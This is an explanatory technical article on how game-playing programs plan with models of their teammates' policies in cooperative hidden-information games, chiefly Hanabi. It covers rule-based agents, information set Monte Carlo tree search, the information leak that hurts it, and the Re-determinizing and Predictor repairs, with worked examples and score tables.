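# Planning with a model of other players' policies in cooperative games with hidden information

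## What must a player work out when teammates see different cards?

Planning with a partner model is a method in artificial intelligence for choosing moves in a team game where each player sees something the others do not. The program simulates many possible continuations of the game and picks the move that led to the best results. It can choose its own moves in these simulations, but it needs some assumption about how its teammates will move. A partner model is one such assumption. It represents how a teammate plays, and the program uses it to choose that teammate's moves in the simulations. The planning player is called the searcher, and its teammates are its partners. Researchers have studied the method in simulated robot teams and especially in the card game Hanabi.

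### Hanabi and the worth of a hint

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI because players share one goal but hold different information. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in each colour. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand except their own. Each hand has five cards in games of two or three players and four in larger games.

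On its turn a player does one of three things:

- **Hint.** The player spends one of the team's eight information tokens and points out all of another player's cards of one colour or one rank. At least one card must match. The cards left out also tell their holder something, since they cannot be of that colour or rank.
- **Discard.** The player throws a card away face up, draws a replacement and recovers one token. The rules forbid this when the team already has all eight.
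- **Play.** The player puts down a card without necessarily knowing what it is. If it comes next in its colour, it goes on the stack. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives. Either way the player draws a new card. Completing a stack returns a token.

The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has taken one last turn after the deck runs out. The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero, but much of the research before 2019 counted the cards played before then, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

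Hint tokens are scarce. Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game, and the team has 25 cards to play, each with a colour and a rank to identify. Good teams therefore convey more with a hint than its literal content. In one of the paper's examples, a player holds a red 1, which is playable now, and a yellow 1, which is not. Pointing out the 1s leaves the player unsure which to play. Pointing out the red card doesn't reveal its rank, but a human teammate will probably wonder why the hint was given, conclude that the card must be playable, and play it. A partner that plays only cards it can prove to be playable would not act on the same hint, and the team would have to use a second token to identify the rank.

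So a player can't judge a hint's value from the hint alone. An extreme case is what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, in which no player tries to inform the others and every player ignores the hints it receives. No player can gain by changing its behavior alone, because its teammates would ignore an informative hint and their own hints contain no useful information.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a small game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must say which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. (Either player can also end the game early for a point or less.) Either "light on means cat" or "light on means dog" would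 work perfectly if both players used it. Suppose Bob always guesses, and reads the light as Alice intends with probability $p$. Signalling is then worth $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$ points on average, while removing the wall is worth a certain 5, so signalling is better only if $p$ exceeds three quarters. With a stranger, $p$ is one half and signalling is worth 0 on average. Alice's decision therefore depends on her estimate of $p$, which is about the simplest model of a partner there could be.

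### A partner as a list of rules

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for everything a player may have observed. Some policies are neural networks with millions of learned weights. Others fit on an index card. A rule-based Hanabi agent has an ordered list of rules, and on each turn it goes down the list and acts on the first rule that applies and that the game permits. Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents*, wrote several of these, including one named IGGI, whose list runs as follows:

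1. Play a card if its exact identity is certain and it is playable.
2. Play a card that is guaranteed to be playable, even if its identity is not fully known. A card known to be a 1, before any stack has begun, is an example.
3. Find the next player who holds a useful card and tell that player the card's missing colour or rank.
4. Discard a card already known to be unplayable, such as a 1 when all five stacks have begun.
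5. Discard the card held longest.

IGGI is a modified version of Cautious, an agent its designers based on human play. Cautious's last rule is to discard a random card. IGGI discards its oldest card instead, and this single change makes it much easier to predict.

At the start of a two-player game, IGGI might have no information about its own hand while its partner holds a blue 1. IGGI's first two rules do not apply, so it follows the third and gives a hint about the blue 1. Later, when the hint tokens have run out, the third rule is illegal. If IGGI still has no useful information about its own cards, it moves to the fifth rule and discards its oldest card, which might be the team's only red 5.

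A human partner who sees this coming would want to point out the 5 as a warning. As the list stands, the warning achieves nothing, because the fifth rule looks only at how long IGGI has held the card. What would save the 5 is a hint that triggers an earlier rule, for instance one that lets IGGI prove that some other card is playable. IGGI will then play that card instead of discarding. A player can find this out only by consulting the list, and general good sense about Hanabi points the wrong way. (The same paper has an agent called Flawed, with deliberately bad habits, for which this kind of knowledge matters even more.)

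### What each player knows, and with whom it has practised

Even if a searching player knows its partner's policy perfectly, it faces a second difficulty in using that policy, because the two players see different cards. A player's information set is the set of all game states that it cannot tell apart, given what it has observed. In Hanabi, these states differ in the player's own hand and in the order of the deck. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* that, at the start of a two-player game, a player might see any of nearly ten million hands across the table.

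A belief is a probability distribution over those possibilities. The searcher can form a first belief by counting the cards it can't see. In a two-player game, it sees five cards at the start, which leaves 45 unseen, so if none of the five is a red 1, each card in its own hand is a red 1 with probability 3/45. Counting uses only the literal information in the partner's moves, so a searcher that knows how its partner chooses hints can form a more accurate belief.

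Players who expect to play together often settle on conventions, which are meanings they attach to an action beyond what the rules give it. Human Hanabi players have written guides to these conventions. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) cites one guide, the H-Group conventions, as something partners can agree on in advance without having played together. Learning programs also develop conventions, usually without anyone choosing them. The standard training method is self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. Cross-play pairs agents that were trained or written separately, and the usual score is an average over seat assignments.

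An agent that scores well in self-play can fail with a partner trained separately. One learning agent that Bard and colleagues tested averaged 22.73 points in two-player self-play, but teams of agents from independent training runs scored only slightly above zero. Each agent had learned a private code that its partner did not share. Chirra and colleagues describe newer training methods as scoring well in Hanabi both in self-play and between separate runs of the same method, though these methods do not account for conventions that partners agree on beforehand.

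Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with partners without having trained or agreed on a strategy together. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) characterises it by three assumptions: the players have had no prior coordination, they all share an objective, and the learner does not control its teammates. The learner may influence a teammate's actions, but only in ways the teammate's policy already allows. It may also know something about that policy beforehand, perhaps from an expert who has worked with the same teammate.

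Papers on cooperative games often call a model of a teammate an "opponent model", which can mislead newcomers. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the term to early work on competitive games such as chess. Goodman (2019), in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi*, uses it for fellow players in a game with no opponents.

### Turning a team problem into a single-agent problem

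A game like Hanabi is formally a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which several agents share one reward but each receives its own observations. Finding the best joint policy is extremely hard. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) explains that each agent's best decision depends on what the others may have seen and what they will do later, and the others face the same problem. Even with two agents, the worst case belongs to NEXP, a class whose hardest problems no algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

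Fixing the partners' policies breaks the circle. Write $\pi_i$ for the searcher's policy, $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone else, and $J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for the average final score when they all play together. The searcher's best response is then

$$\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}),$$

which reads: hold $\pi_{-i}$ still, try every policy the searcher could adopt, and keep whichever scores highest. *Who Needs to Know?* (2023) defines this as a set, since several policies may tie.

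To see why this is a problem for one agent, look at a single round of a two-player game. Let $e$ stand for the full situation, meaning all the cards, the order of the deck, and everything the partner has observed. The searcher makes move $a$. The partner, $j$, has now seen some history $\tau_j$, which includes $a$, and answers with move $b$ with probability $\pi_j(b \mid \tau_j)$. The chance of ending up in a new situation $e'$ is

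$$P(e' \mid e, a) = \sum_{b} \pi_j(b \mid \tau_j)\, T(e' \mid e, a, b),$$

where $T$ contains the rules of the game: the probability of reaching $e'$ once both moves are known. The partner's choice has become one more factor in the odds, on the same footing as the draw of a card. What remains is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent acts in a world it cannot fully see. Lerer and colleagues use exactly this step in Hanabi. When all players but one follow a known policy, they write, the game is "effectively a single-agent POMDP" for the player who searches.

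If the partner is IGGI, and its choices within each rule are also fixed, the sum has only one term, because IGGI always takes the same action after the same history. The shuffle is the only chance event in Hanabi, and $e$ already includes the deck order, so nothing in the equation is random. The searcher is then uncertain only about which $e$ it is in. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) proves a general result of this kind for partners whose policies are small deterministic automata.

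The partner's history has to be part of $e$ because the partner acts on what it has seen, not on the true state of the game. Tracking histories generally takes a lot of computation, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. To avoid this growth, You and colleagues model each partner as an automaton with a limited number of internal states. Hanabi is easier in one respect because every move is public, so once the searcher assumes a particular hand for itself, it can reconstruct exactly what the partner sees.

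A partner with a fixed policy can still change its behavior during the game. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) points out that the partner's policy may be any mapping from histories to action probabilities, including a learning algorithm. A partner that becomes more careful after losing a life still has a fixed policy in this sense, since the lost life is part of its history.

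Czechowski and Oliehoek (2020), in *Decentralized MCTS via Learned Teammate Models*, prove for games with nothing hidden that the team's expected score cannot fall when one player switches to a best response and the others keep their policies. The same reasoning applies to hidden cards, since the searcher could always keep its old policy, so its best response must score at least as well. This guarantee is modest because the team can still get stuck at a low score that neither player can improve alone. For example, if a partner ignores hints, the searcher's best response is to stop trying to inform it. The guarantee also holds only when the partner follows the $\pi_{-i}$ in the formula. If the partner plays differently, the team's expected score can fall.

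### Monte Carlo tree search

For a game the size of Hanabi nobody can compute the best response exactly, so searchers approximate it. The usual tool is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006. According to Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, it lifted Go programs from average amateur level to advanced amateur level. The algorithm grows a tree whose nodes are game states and whose branches are moves. It repeats four steps until time runs out:

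1. **Selection.** Starting from the current state, follow branches already in the tree, choosing at each node by a formula that weighs past results against lack of trials.
2. **Expansion.** On reaching a state with an untried move, try one and add the resulting state to the tree.
3. **Rollout.** From the new state, play the game to its end with some quick policy, often random moves, and note the score.
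4. **Backpropagation.** Pass that score back up the path, updating the visit count and average score of every move along it.

The formula in the selection step is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. In Goodman's notation the search picks the move $a$ with the largest

$$J(a) = V(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n(a)}}.$$

Here $J$ is the priority of a move, no longer the team's expected score. $V(a)$ is the average result of the simulations that took move $a$ at this node, $n(a)$ is the number of those simulations, and $N$ is the number of visits to the node. The square root is a bonus for moves that have been tried less often. It shrinks as $n(a)$ grows and rises slowly while the search tries other moves. The constant $C$ sets the size of the bonus. When results are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $\sqrt{2}$ is the usual starting value, which people then tune to the game.

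Suppose a searcher in Hanabi has run 20 simulations from the current position and has divided the final scores by 25:

| Move | Visits $n(a)$ | Average $V(a)$ | Bonus with $C=\sqrt{2}$ | $J(a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 10 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.37 |
| Play | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Discard | 4 | 0.45 | 1.22 | 1.67 |

The next simulation starts with the discard, even though it has the lowest average, because four trials are not much evidence. If the rollout goes badly and the team finishes with 5 points, or 0.20, backpropagation lowers the average for discarding to 0.40 over five visits, and its $J$ falls to 1.504. Playing a card now has the highest $J$, at 1.507, so the search tries it next. With $C = 0.1$, the bonuses would have been tiny and the search would have gone back to the hint instead of trying the discard. If time ran out now, the searcher would give the hint, which has the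 highest average. The algorithm can stop at any time and return an answer, and more simulations generally make that answer more reliable.

The four steps don't specify how to choose the hidden cards in a simulated game when the searcher cannot see its own hand, or how its partners move. The common way to choose the cards is determinization, which means guessing all the hidden cards and simulating as if the guess were true. Information set MCTS (IS-MCTS) makes a new guess for every simulation. Partners' moves matter because, as Czechowski and Oliehoek observe, a simulator needs actions from the whole team before it can produce the next state. The searcher can consider every combination of its teammates' moves, though the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team, or it can make an educated guess about what they will do.

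## What does ordinary tree search assume about the other players, and why does that fail in Hanabi?

Determinization lets a simulation start from a guess at the hidden cards. The program makes this guess by dealing the unseen cards at random, consistent with everything the searcher has observed.

### Searching with every card face up

A single guess would be a poor basis for a decision. Perfect Information Monte Carlo makes many guesses and searches each one separately. Write $v(a,d)$ for the score that move $a$ can reach in deal $d$ when all players see all the cards. The program plays the move with the largest total

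$$\sum_d v(a,d)$$

over the deals it sampled. Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse (2012), in *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search*, credit the bridge program GIB with reaching the level of human experts this way. Programs still search on guessed deals: *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) does so in a digital card game, Legends of Code and Magic.

The method's best-known weakness is strategy fusion, which occurs when the search lets a player choose differently in situations that look identical to that player. A player can't tell apart the states in an information set, so its policy must be the same in all of them. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) writes this constraint as $\pi(\cdot|h) = \pi(\cdot|h')$ for any two histories $h$ and $h'$ in the same information set.

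Cowling and colleagues illustrate the error with a one-player game. The player can stop and take a sure reward of, say, 0.5, or continue and choose between two moves. A hidden fact determines which move scores 1 and which scores −1. The player can only guess, so continuing is worth 0 on average. If a program searches each deal separately, it can find the move that scores 1 in that deal, so it always values continuing at 1 and gives up the sure 0.5.

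For the same reason, the program assigns no value to information. Cowling and colleagues repeat a criticism from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, which calls the method "averaging over clairvoyance" and points out that it will never choose a move in order to learn or hide something. In Hanabi, the search treats a hint as only using up a token, because it assumes that everyone can already see all the cards.

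Another weakness, non-locality, concerns which deals the program samples. In Goodman's example from whist, players rarely lead a low heart when they hold the ace of hearts, so a low heart from an opponent makes it less likely that the opponent has the ace. A program that deals the unseen cards uniformly at random ignores this. Cowling and colleagues also deal uniformly. They had some reason to, having found that even a perfect model of the opponent only slightly improved play in a simplified version of the Chinese card game Dou Di Zhu.

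### One tree for all the deals

IS-MCTS removes strategy fusion from the searcher's own decisions. It samples a new deal for each simulation but collects the statistics in one tree, whose nodes represent information sets. In the one-player game, both versions of the hidden fact now lead to the same node, where each of the two further moves averages 0, so the program takes the 0.5. Using one tree also saves time, because the program no longer searches many nearly identical ones. The method is still in use. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), for example, chooses moves with it in games with hidden information.

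Other players' turns need extra care, because the moves open to them may depend on cards that the searcher has only guessed. The program considers only the moves that are legal in the current deal, and the UCB formula changes to

$$J(a) = V(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_a}{n(a)}},$$

where $N_a$ counts only the visits on which move $a$ was available. Suppose a node has had 1,000 visits, and one move was legal on just ten of them and was tried each time. With $C=1$, the original formula gives this move a bonus of 0.83 and the new one gives it 0.48. Without the change, the search would spend far too many simulations on rare moves.

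In the single-observer form of IS-MCTS, the tree represents the searcher's view of the game. The program uses the formula for everyone's moves, and judges each move by how well it turned out for the player making it. So it assumes that the others play to win. It also assumes, in effect, that they know what the searcher knows, since every deal behind those averages fits the searcher's knowledge. (Goodman describes this form more simply, as one in which opponents move at random. That is closer to a variant for games with hidden moves. When several of an opponent's moves look the same to the searcher, the variant picks one of them at random.)

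The multiple-observer form gives each player its own tree, and every simulation moves down all the trees at once. On a player's turn, the program uses the statistics in that player's tree to choose a move, and situations that the player can't distinguish share a node. This helps in a game from *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, where a player can leave and lose 0.6 points or stay for a round of rock-paper-scissors, which is worth 0 on average. If the search lets the opponent respond to each throw separately, the opponent wins every time, so staying appears to be worth −1 and the player leaves. In the multiple-observer form, the opponent's tree has one node for all three throws, so the opponent can't base its response on the player's throw.

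But separate trees hide only what happens during the simulation. Every deal comes from the searcher's own information set, so it contains everything the searcher knew beforehand. The simulated players choose their moves by averaging over only these deals.

This may do little harm against opponents, but Hanabi is a much harder case. Cowling and colleagues tested IS-MCTS on a *Lord of the Rings* board game in which players can't see the identities of each other's pieces. All three versions (the single-observer form, its variant for hidden moves, and the multiple-observer form) did better than searching separate deals, and they did not differ significantly from one another.

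### The red two

In Goodman's example, player A sees that the next player, B, holds a red 2. The red 1 is already on its stack, so the red 2 is playable, but B doesn't know its card is playable. A only has to guess its own hand when it starts a simulation, so B's card is a red 2 in every simulation A runs.

Each time the search has B play the red 2 on B's turn, the team gains a point, so the move's average rises and the UCB formula selects it more often. The simulated B soon plays the card routinely, whether A has just given a hint about it, discarded, or hinted to someone else. The hint doesn't change B's available moves or their results, so its only effect in the tree is to use up a token. Without a hint, the real B would have no particular reason to play the card.

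This is strategy fusion in the partner's decisions. For all B knows, the card could be a yellow 5 or a green 3, and B would have to act the same way in each case, but the search lets B play the card because it is a red 2. Goodman describes this as a leak of information from the searcher into its model of the other players. It makes the search too optimistic about what will happen if A says nothing, whereas the search was too pessimistic in the rock-paper-scissors example, where the player with too much knowledge was an opponent.

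Świechowski and colleagues also report the criticism that IS-MCTS leaks the searcher's private information through its simulated games. In most card games, that information is about the searcher's own hand, and Goodman points out that a simulated opponent gets little chance to exploit it until after the searcher's next move, much deeper in the tree. In Hanabi, the private information is about the cards the next player is about to use, so the leak affects the second move of the simulation.

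*The Convention Gap* (2026) describes a test for this kind of leak in a Hanabi agent. The test keeps everything the agent has observed fixed, re-deals the agent's own hand and the deck, and checks whether the agent still chooses the same move. The agents in the main study passed in all 1,719 positions, over 111,642 re-deals, and the test caught all four control agents with deliberate leaks. The simulated B would fail because its choice depends on the card it can't see.

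### What the leak does to scores

Walton-Rivers and colleagues put an IS-MCTS agent into teams of rule-based partners and gave it one second per move. It averaged 5.9 points, compared with 4.59 for an agent that picked legal moves at random and 10.96 for the simple rule list IGGI. Walton-Rivers and colleagues attribute the poor result to IS-MCTS spending simulations on moves its partners would never make. Goodman attributes it to the leak, and the two explanations are compatible.

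Goodman ran 500 four-player games for each setting, with the same agent in every seat. With random rollouts, multiple-observer IS-MCTS scored about 3.9 points whether it had 100 milliseconds per move or 3,000. Extra time usually helps MCTS by making its averages more reliable. Here it only made them more reliable estimates of how well the team would do if the partners knew their own cards.

Goodman then replaced the random rollouts with a rule list by van den Bergh and colleagues. Its first rule is to play a card that is at least 60% likely to be playable, provided the team has more than one life left. Scores rose to 11.4 points at 100 milliseconds and 18.4 at 3,000. Partners still played as if they could see their own cards inside the tree, but in the rollouts they followed rules that take account of hints, so an earlier hint could affect the final score. Even so, the search added little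 for the time it took. The rule list without search averages 17.2 points and takes less than a millisecond per move, while the search reached only 16.8 after a full second.

### Dealing the partner a new hand

Goodman's repair is called Re-determinizing IS-MCTS. The idea is to deal a partner a new hand whenever the simulation reaches that partner's turn. One simulation goes like this:

1. The program deals the searcher a random hand that fits the hints it has received.
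2. When the simulation reaches a partner's turn, the program stores that partner's real hand and deals it a random one. The new hand has to fit what the partner knows about its own cards.
3. The program selects the partner's move with the UCB formula and carries it out with the new hand. If the partner plays a card, the card that reaches the table is the one from the new hand.
4. When the partner's turn ends, the program restores the real hand as far as it can. After a hint it can restore all of it. After a play or a discard, one card has gone, and the program also has to replace any card that no longer fits the state of the game.
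5. The simulation continues with the next player. Once it leaves the tree, rollout and backpropagation work as usual.

Suppose B already knows that the red 2 is red but not that it is a 2, and the only red card B can see is the 1 on the stack. Nine red cards are unaccounted for, and two of them are 2s. If A gives no hint about the card and B plays it, the play succeeds in two simulations out of nine and loses a life in the others. If A first tells B that the card is a 2, the play succeeds every time. Hinting and not hinting now lead to different averages, so the search can find that the hint is worth using a token.

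Van den Bergh and colleagues had already tried re-dealing hands in 2016. Their simulations stopped after a few moves and gave the team unlimited lives, so reckless plays carried no penalty. Goodman's version plays the game to the end and counts lost lives.

The repair alone didn't produce a good player. With random rollouts, it scored 4.3 points at 100 milliseconds and 5.2 at 3,000. With the rule-based rollouts, it scored about the same as ordinary IS-MCTS at the longer budget. One problem was the number of possible moves. A player in a four-player game may have four cards to play, four to discard and up to 24 hints to give. At 100 milliseconds, the deepest branch of the tree was only about three moves long, too short to reach the searcher's next turn.

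Goodman therefore allowed only moves from a list of nine rules. One rule is to tell another player about a playable card, and another is to play a card that is at least 70% likely to be playable. This cut the maximum number of moves from 32 to nine. With random rollouts and three seconds per move, the deepest branch grew from about five moves to 11.

Average scores in four-player games changed as follows when the time per move rose from 100 to 3,000 milliseconds:

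| Moves in the tree | Rollouts | Multiple-observer IS-MCTS | Re-determinizing IS-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All legal moves | Random | 3.9 to 3.9 | 4.3 to 5.2 |
| All legal moves | Rule-based | 11.4 to 18.4 | 11.9 to 18.5 |
| Nine rules only | Random | 9.5 to 10.7 | 17.4 to 18.1 |
| Nine rules only | Rule-based | 7.1 to 9.0 | 17.4 to 19.8 |

With the restricted moves, re-dealing added 7.5 to 7.9 points with random rollouts and 10.3 to 11.1 with rule-based ones. Goodman puts the overall benefit at 8 to 11 points.

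The bigger of these gains is a little misleading because most of it comes from the ordinary search getting worse. With rule-based rollouts and three seconds per move, the restriction cut the score of ordinary IS-MCTS from 18.4 to 9.0, and Goodman doesn't explain why. The repaired search only rose from 18.5 to 19.8. The results with random rollouts are better evidence for the repair. Both searches improved when Goodman restricted their moves, but at three seconds per move the one that re-dealt hands improved by about 13 points and the other by about seven.

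Goodman raised the best four-player score at three seconds further, to 20.8, by adding a convention. Every player treated a hint that picked out a single card in the next player's hand as an instruction to play it, unless the player could tell that the card wasn't playable.

### Impossible games

Re-dealing a partner's hand can lead the search to simulate a game that the searcher knows isn't the real one. Suppose B has no information about the red 2, and the new deal turns it into a yellow 5. B plays it while the yellow stack is empty. The team loses a life and the only yellow 5 goes to the discard pile, so the team can no longer score 25 points. In the real game, the same play would have put the red 2 on its stack and scored a point.

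The imagined loss is useful evidence for B's decision, because B can't rule out a yellow 5. But backpropagation carries the final score up to the root, where A is choosing its own move and knows the card is a red 2. A needs a simulation in which B's choice depends on what B can see, while the result depends on the card B actually holds.

Goodman calls this a significant theoretical weakness, because the result of a simulated game should in principle update only the nodes from which that game could have arisen. Goodman suspects that these false results explain why some scores fell slightly when the search had ten seconds per move instead of one. But the drops were at most 0.3 points, no more than the standard error of the ten-second scores, so they may be due to chance.

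Cowling, Whitehouse and Powley found a more principled solution in 2015 for *The Resistance*, a game in which players try to work out which of them are spies. Their program keeps a separate tree for every information set that another player might be in. Some simulations start from a situation that the searcher knows is false but the other players can't rule out, and these update the trees that match it. This gives a much better model of the other players and gives the searcher a reason to bluff. The method is practical in *The Resistance* because it needs few trees. In a five-player game with two spies, a player is either loyal or a spy with one of four possible accomplices, which makes five information sets. Goodman puts the most for any player at six. He estimates the number at about 100,000 at the start of a Hanabi game with four cards per hand.

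Goodman's agent won the 2018 Hanabi competition at the Computational Intelligence in Games conference despite the flaw. Because the competition allowed only 40 milliseconds per move, Goodman left out rollouts and estimated final scores with a small neural network trained on data from slower searches. When Re-determinizing IS-MCTS had ten seconds per move and used both the rule-based rollouts and the convention, it scored 20.5 points with two players and 22.0 with three. By the time Goodman's report appeared in 2019, a hand-written program called SmartBot had averaged higher scores, 23.0 with two players and 23.1 with three, under the stricter rule that a team scores nothing if it loses all its lives.

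The competition had two tracks. In the Mirror track, all the players were copies of one agent. Re-determinizing IS-MCTS was a reasonable choice there. It corrects what a simulated partner can see, but it still picks the partner's moves by search, much as the searcher picks its own. A partner that follows a fixed list of rules, such as IGGI, doesn't choose its moves by search. For the Mixed track, where partners were unknown agents, Goodman used a method based on Predictor IS-MCTS, which takes partners' moves from models of their policies, and added a running estimate of which policy each partner was using.

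## What changes in selection, expansion and rollout when a partner model is added?

In Predictor IS-MCTS, designed by Walton-Rivers and colleagues, the partner model only has to take a game state and return one action that the partner might take there. The search uses only this action, so the model can be a rule list, a neural network or anything else that returns an action for every state. Albrecht and Stone describe a different use, in which the model only identifies the partner's general type, and the agent picks a ready-made strategy that works well with that type.

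The method grew out of a simpler game, Tiny Co-op, a grid world where a door opens only while an agent stands on its button, so agents have to help each other reach their goals. MCTS did well there when paired with a copy of itself but struggled with a "follower", an agent that goes wherever its partner directs it. The search tree did not represent a partner that follows directions, so most of the states in it were wrong. Adding a model of the follower improved the results significantly. Walton-Rivers (2022), in *Evaluating the Effects on Monte Carlo Tree Search of Predicting Co-operative Agent Behaviour*, likewise found that MCTS did better with a perfect model of its partner than when it assumed a random partner in a two-player puzzle game.

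In Hanabi, Walton-Rivers and colleagues gave the searcher a copy of every agent on its team. They seeded the copies randomly, so the searcher knew each partner's strategy but could not predict its random choices, such as which card the Cautious agent would discard.

### One simulation

The whole algorithm fits in a few lines:

```
repeat until time runs out:
    deal the searcher a random hand that fits its hints
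    shuffle the remaining cards into a deck
    start at the root of the tree

    # selection and expansion
    until the simulation adds a new node or the game ends:
        if it is the searcher's turn:
            try a legal move that is new at this node, or
            if there is none, take the move with the highest UCB value
        else:
            take the move that this partner's model returns
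        follow that move in the tree, adding a node if needed

    # rollout
    until the game ends:
        if it is the searcher's turn: take a random legal move
        else: take the move that this partner's model returns

    # backpropagation
    update the averages along the path with the final score

play the move with the highest average at the root
```

The searcher's own turns work as they do in IS-MCTS. On a partner's turn, the program follows the action given by the model instead of comparing averages and giving a bonus to moves it has rarely tried. If that action leads out of the tree, the program adds a node for it, but never for the partner's other legal moves. During the rollout, the program still uses the models to pick the partners' moves and picks the searcher's moves at random.

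Backpropagation works as before, but the average $V(a)$ changes meaning. Each score in it depends on one guess at the hidden cards, the models' replies in that deal, and the searcher's own later moves. So $V(a)$ estimates the team's score if the searcher plays $a$, the partners behave like their models, and the searcher then plays sensibly inside the tree and randomly beyond it.

More simulations extend the sensible part, and the average moves closer to the value of a best response. The random part still lowers the average, because random moves tend to end a game of Hanabi early with a low score. The searcher makes half of the rollout moves in a two-player game and a fifth in a five-player game. Walton-Rivers and colleagues attribute their searcher's weak results with a single partner to this larger share.

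The models also have to be fast. If a partner searches for one second per move, a rollout with 30 partner moves would take half a minute, while Predictor IS-MCTS had one second for its entire decision. Even simple rules take time. With three seconds per move, when Goodman replaced random rollouts with a rule list in Re-determinizing IS-MCTS, the average depth of the deepest node fell from 5.2 moves to 3.8.

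### What a hint is worth

Take the red 2 again, this time in a two-player game. The partner already knows that its card is red, so a hint that it is a 2 would prove that it is playable. Suppose the partner will have 20 legal moves on its next turn (five plays, five discards and ten hints), whether the searcher gives this hint or does something else. Counting only the point for playing the red 2 on that turn, the hint is worth

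$$P(\text{partner plays the red 2} \mid \text{hint}) - P(\text{partner plays the red 2} \mid \text{no hint}).$$

The answer depends on how the simulated partner moves:

| How the simulated partner moves | Plays the red 2 without the hint | Plays it with the hint | Value of the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random among 20 moves | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| By UCB, as in ordinary IS-MCTS, after many simulations | Nearly always | Nearly always | About 0 |
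| By the rule "play a card known to be playable" | Never | Always | 1 point |

In the first two rows, the hint only uses up a token. Only the rule makes the partner's move depend on what the partner has learned. In the third row, the hint still uses up a token the team may need later, but the search now also counts the point gained.

Williams (2019), in *Artificial intelligence in co-operative games with partial observability*, describes a four-player position where a hint is worth more than a guaranteed point. The red and blue stacks are both at 1, and the searcher knows that it holds a red 2. The next player holds a blue 2 but knows only that the card is blue. The two players after that hold a blue 3 and a blue 4, and each knows both the colour and number of its card.

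If the searcher tells the next player which of that player's cards are 2s, the three partners can play the blue 2, 3 and 4 in turn, and the searcher can then play its red 2. If the searcher plays the red 2 immediately, the team gets that point sooner, but none of the partners knows that they have a playable card.

With three copies of IGGI as partner models, the search finds the whole sequence the first time it tries the hint, because IGGI always plays a card it knows to be playable. Partners moving at random would each have up to 28 or 29 legal moves and would produce the sequence only about once in 20,000 simulations.

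### What the model can see

The simulated game has no hidden cards, because the searcher can see its partners' hands and has guessed the rest. The real partner would not see all of this, so the program has to construct the partner's view before it queries the model:

| Cards | In the simulated game | In the partner's view |
|---|---|---|
| The searcher's hand | A guess | Visible, as guessed |
| The partner's own hand | The real cards | Hidden |
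| Other partners' hands | The real cards | Visible |
| Order of the deck | A guess | Hidden |

(The real cards give way to guessed ones as players draw replacements during the simulation.)

Walton-Rivers, Williams and Bartle, in *The 2018 Hanabi competition*, describe software that gives each agent a copy of the game state on its turn. The copy includes the stacks, discards, tokens, other players' cards, hints each player has received and earlier moves. The agent's own cards stay mixed in with the deck, so it can't easily tell which are which. A copy of such an agent needs the same kind of input when used as a partner model.

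Hiding the partner's hand from the model is especially important for rules that estimate odds. Van den Bergh's rule, for example, is to play a card that is at least 60% likely to be playable. If the model could see the card, the odds would always be 0 or 100%, and the simulated partner would again play the red 2 without a hint.

The program carries out the model's chosen move with the partner's real cards. If the partner plays its red 2, a red 2 goes on the stack. This avoids the impossible games that Re-determinizing IS-MCTS can produce, and Goodman did not need to re-deal partners' hands in the version for unknown partners.

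The searcher's own hand is harder to deal with. Its partners can see it, and the searcher can only guess.

### The excluded partners

Walton-Rivers and colleagues left one strong type of partner out of their tests for this reason. These partners use a code from *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015), which was inspired by puzzles where people must work out the colours of their own hats.

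In the simpler version of the code, each of the five players has a hand of four cards, and each hand has a number from 0 to 7. The numbers 0 to 3 mean "play the first card", "play the second card" and so on, and 4 to 7 mean the same for discards. Anyone who can see the hand and the table can work out its number. Write $c_j$ for the number of player $j$'s hand. When player $h$ gives a hint, it adds up the numbers of the other four hands and keeps the remainder after dividing by 8:

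$$g = \sum_{j \neq h} c_j \pmod 8.$$

A hint can be about colour or rank and can go to any of four players, which makes eight kinds of hint, one for each value of $g$. Every other player $i$ then recovers its own number by subtracting the ones it can see, leaving out the hand of the player who gave the hint:

$$c_i = g - \sum_{j \neq h,\, i} c_j \pmod 8.$$

A single hint gives all four players an instruction. In the paper's example, their hands have the numbers 0, 4, 0 and 2, so $g$ is 6. The player whose number is 2 sees 0, 4 and 0, subtracts their sum from 6, and gets 2, which means it should play its third card.

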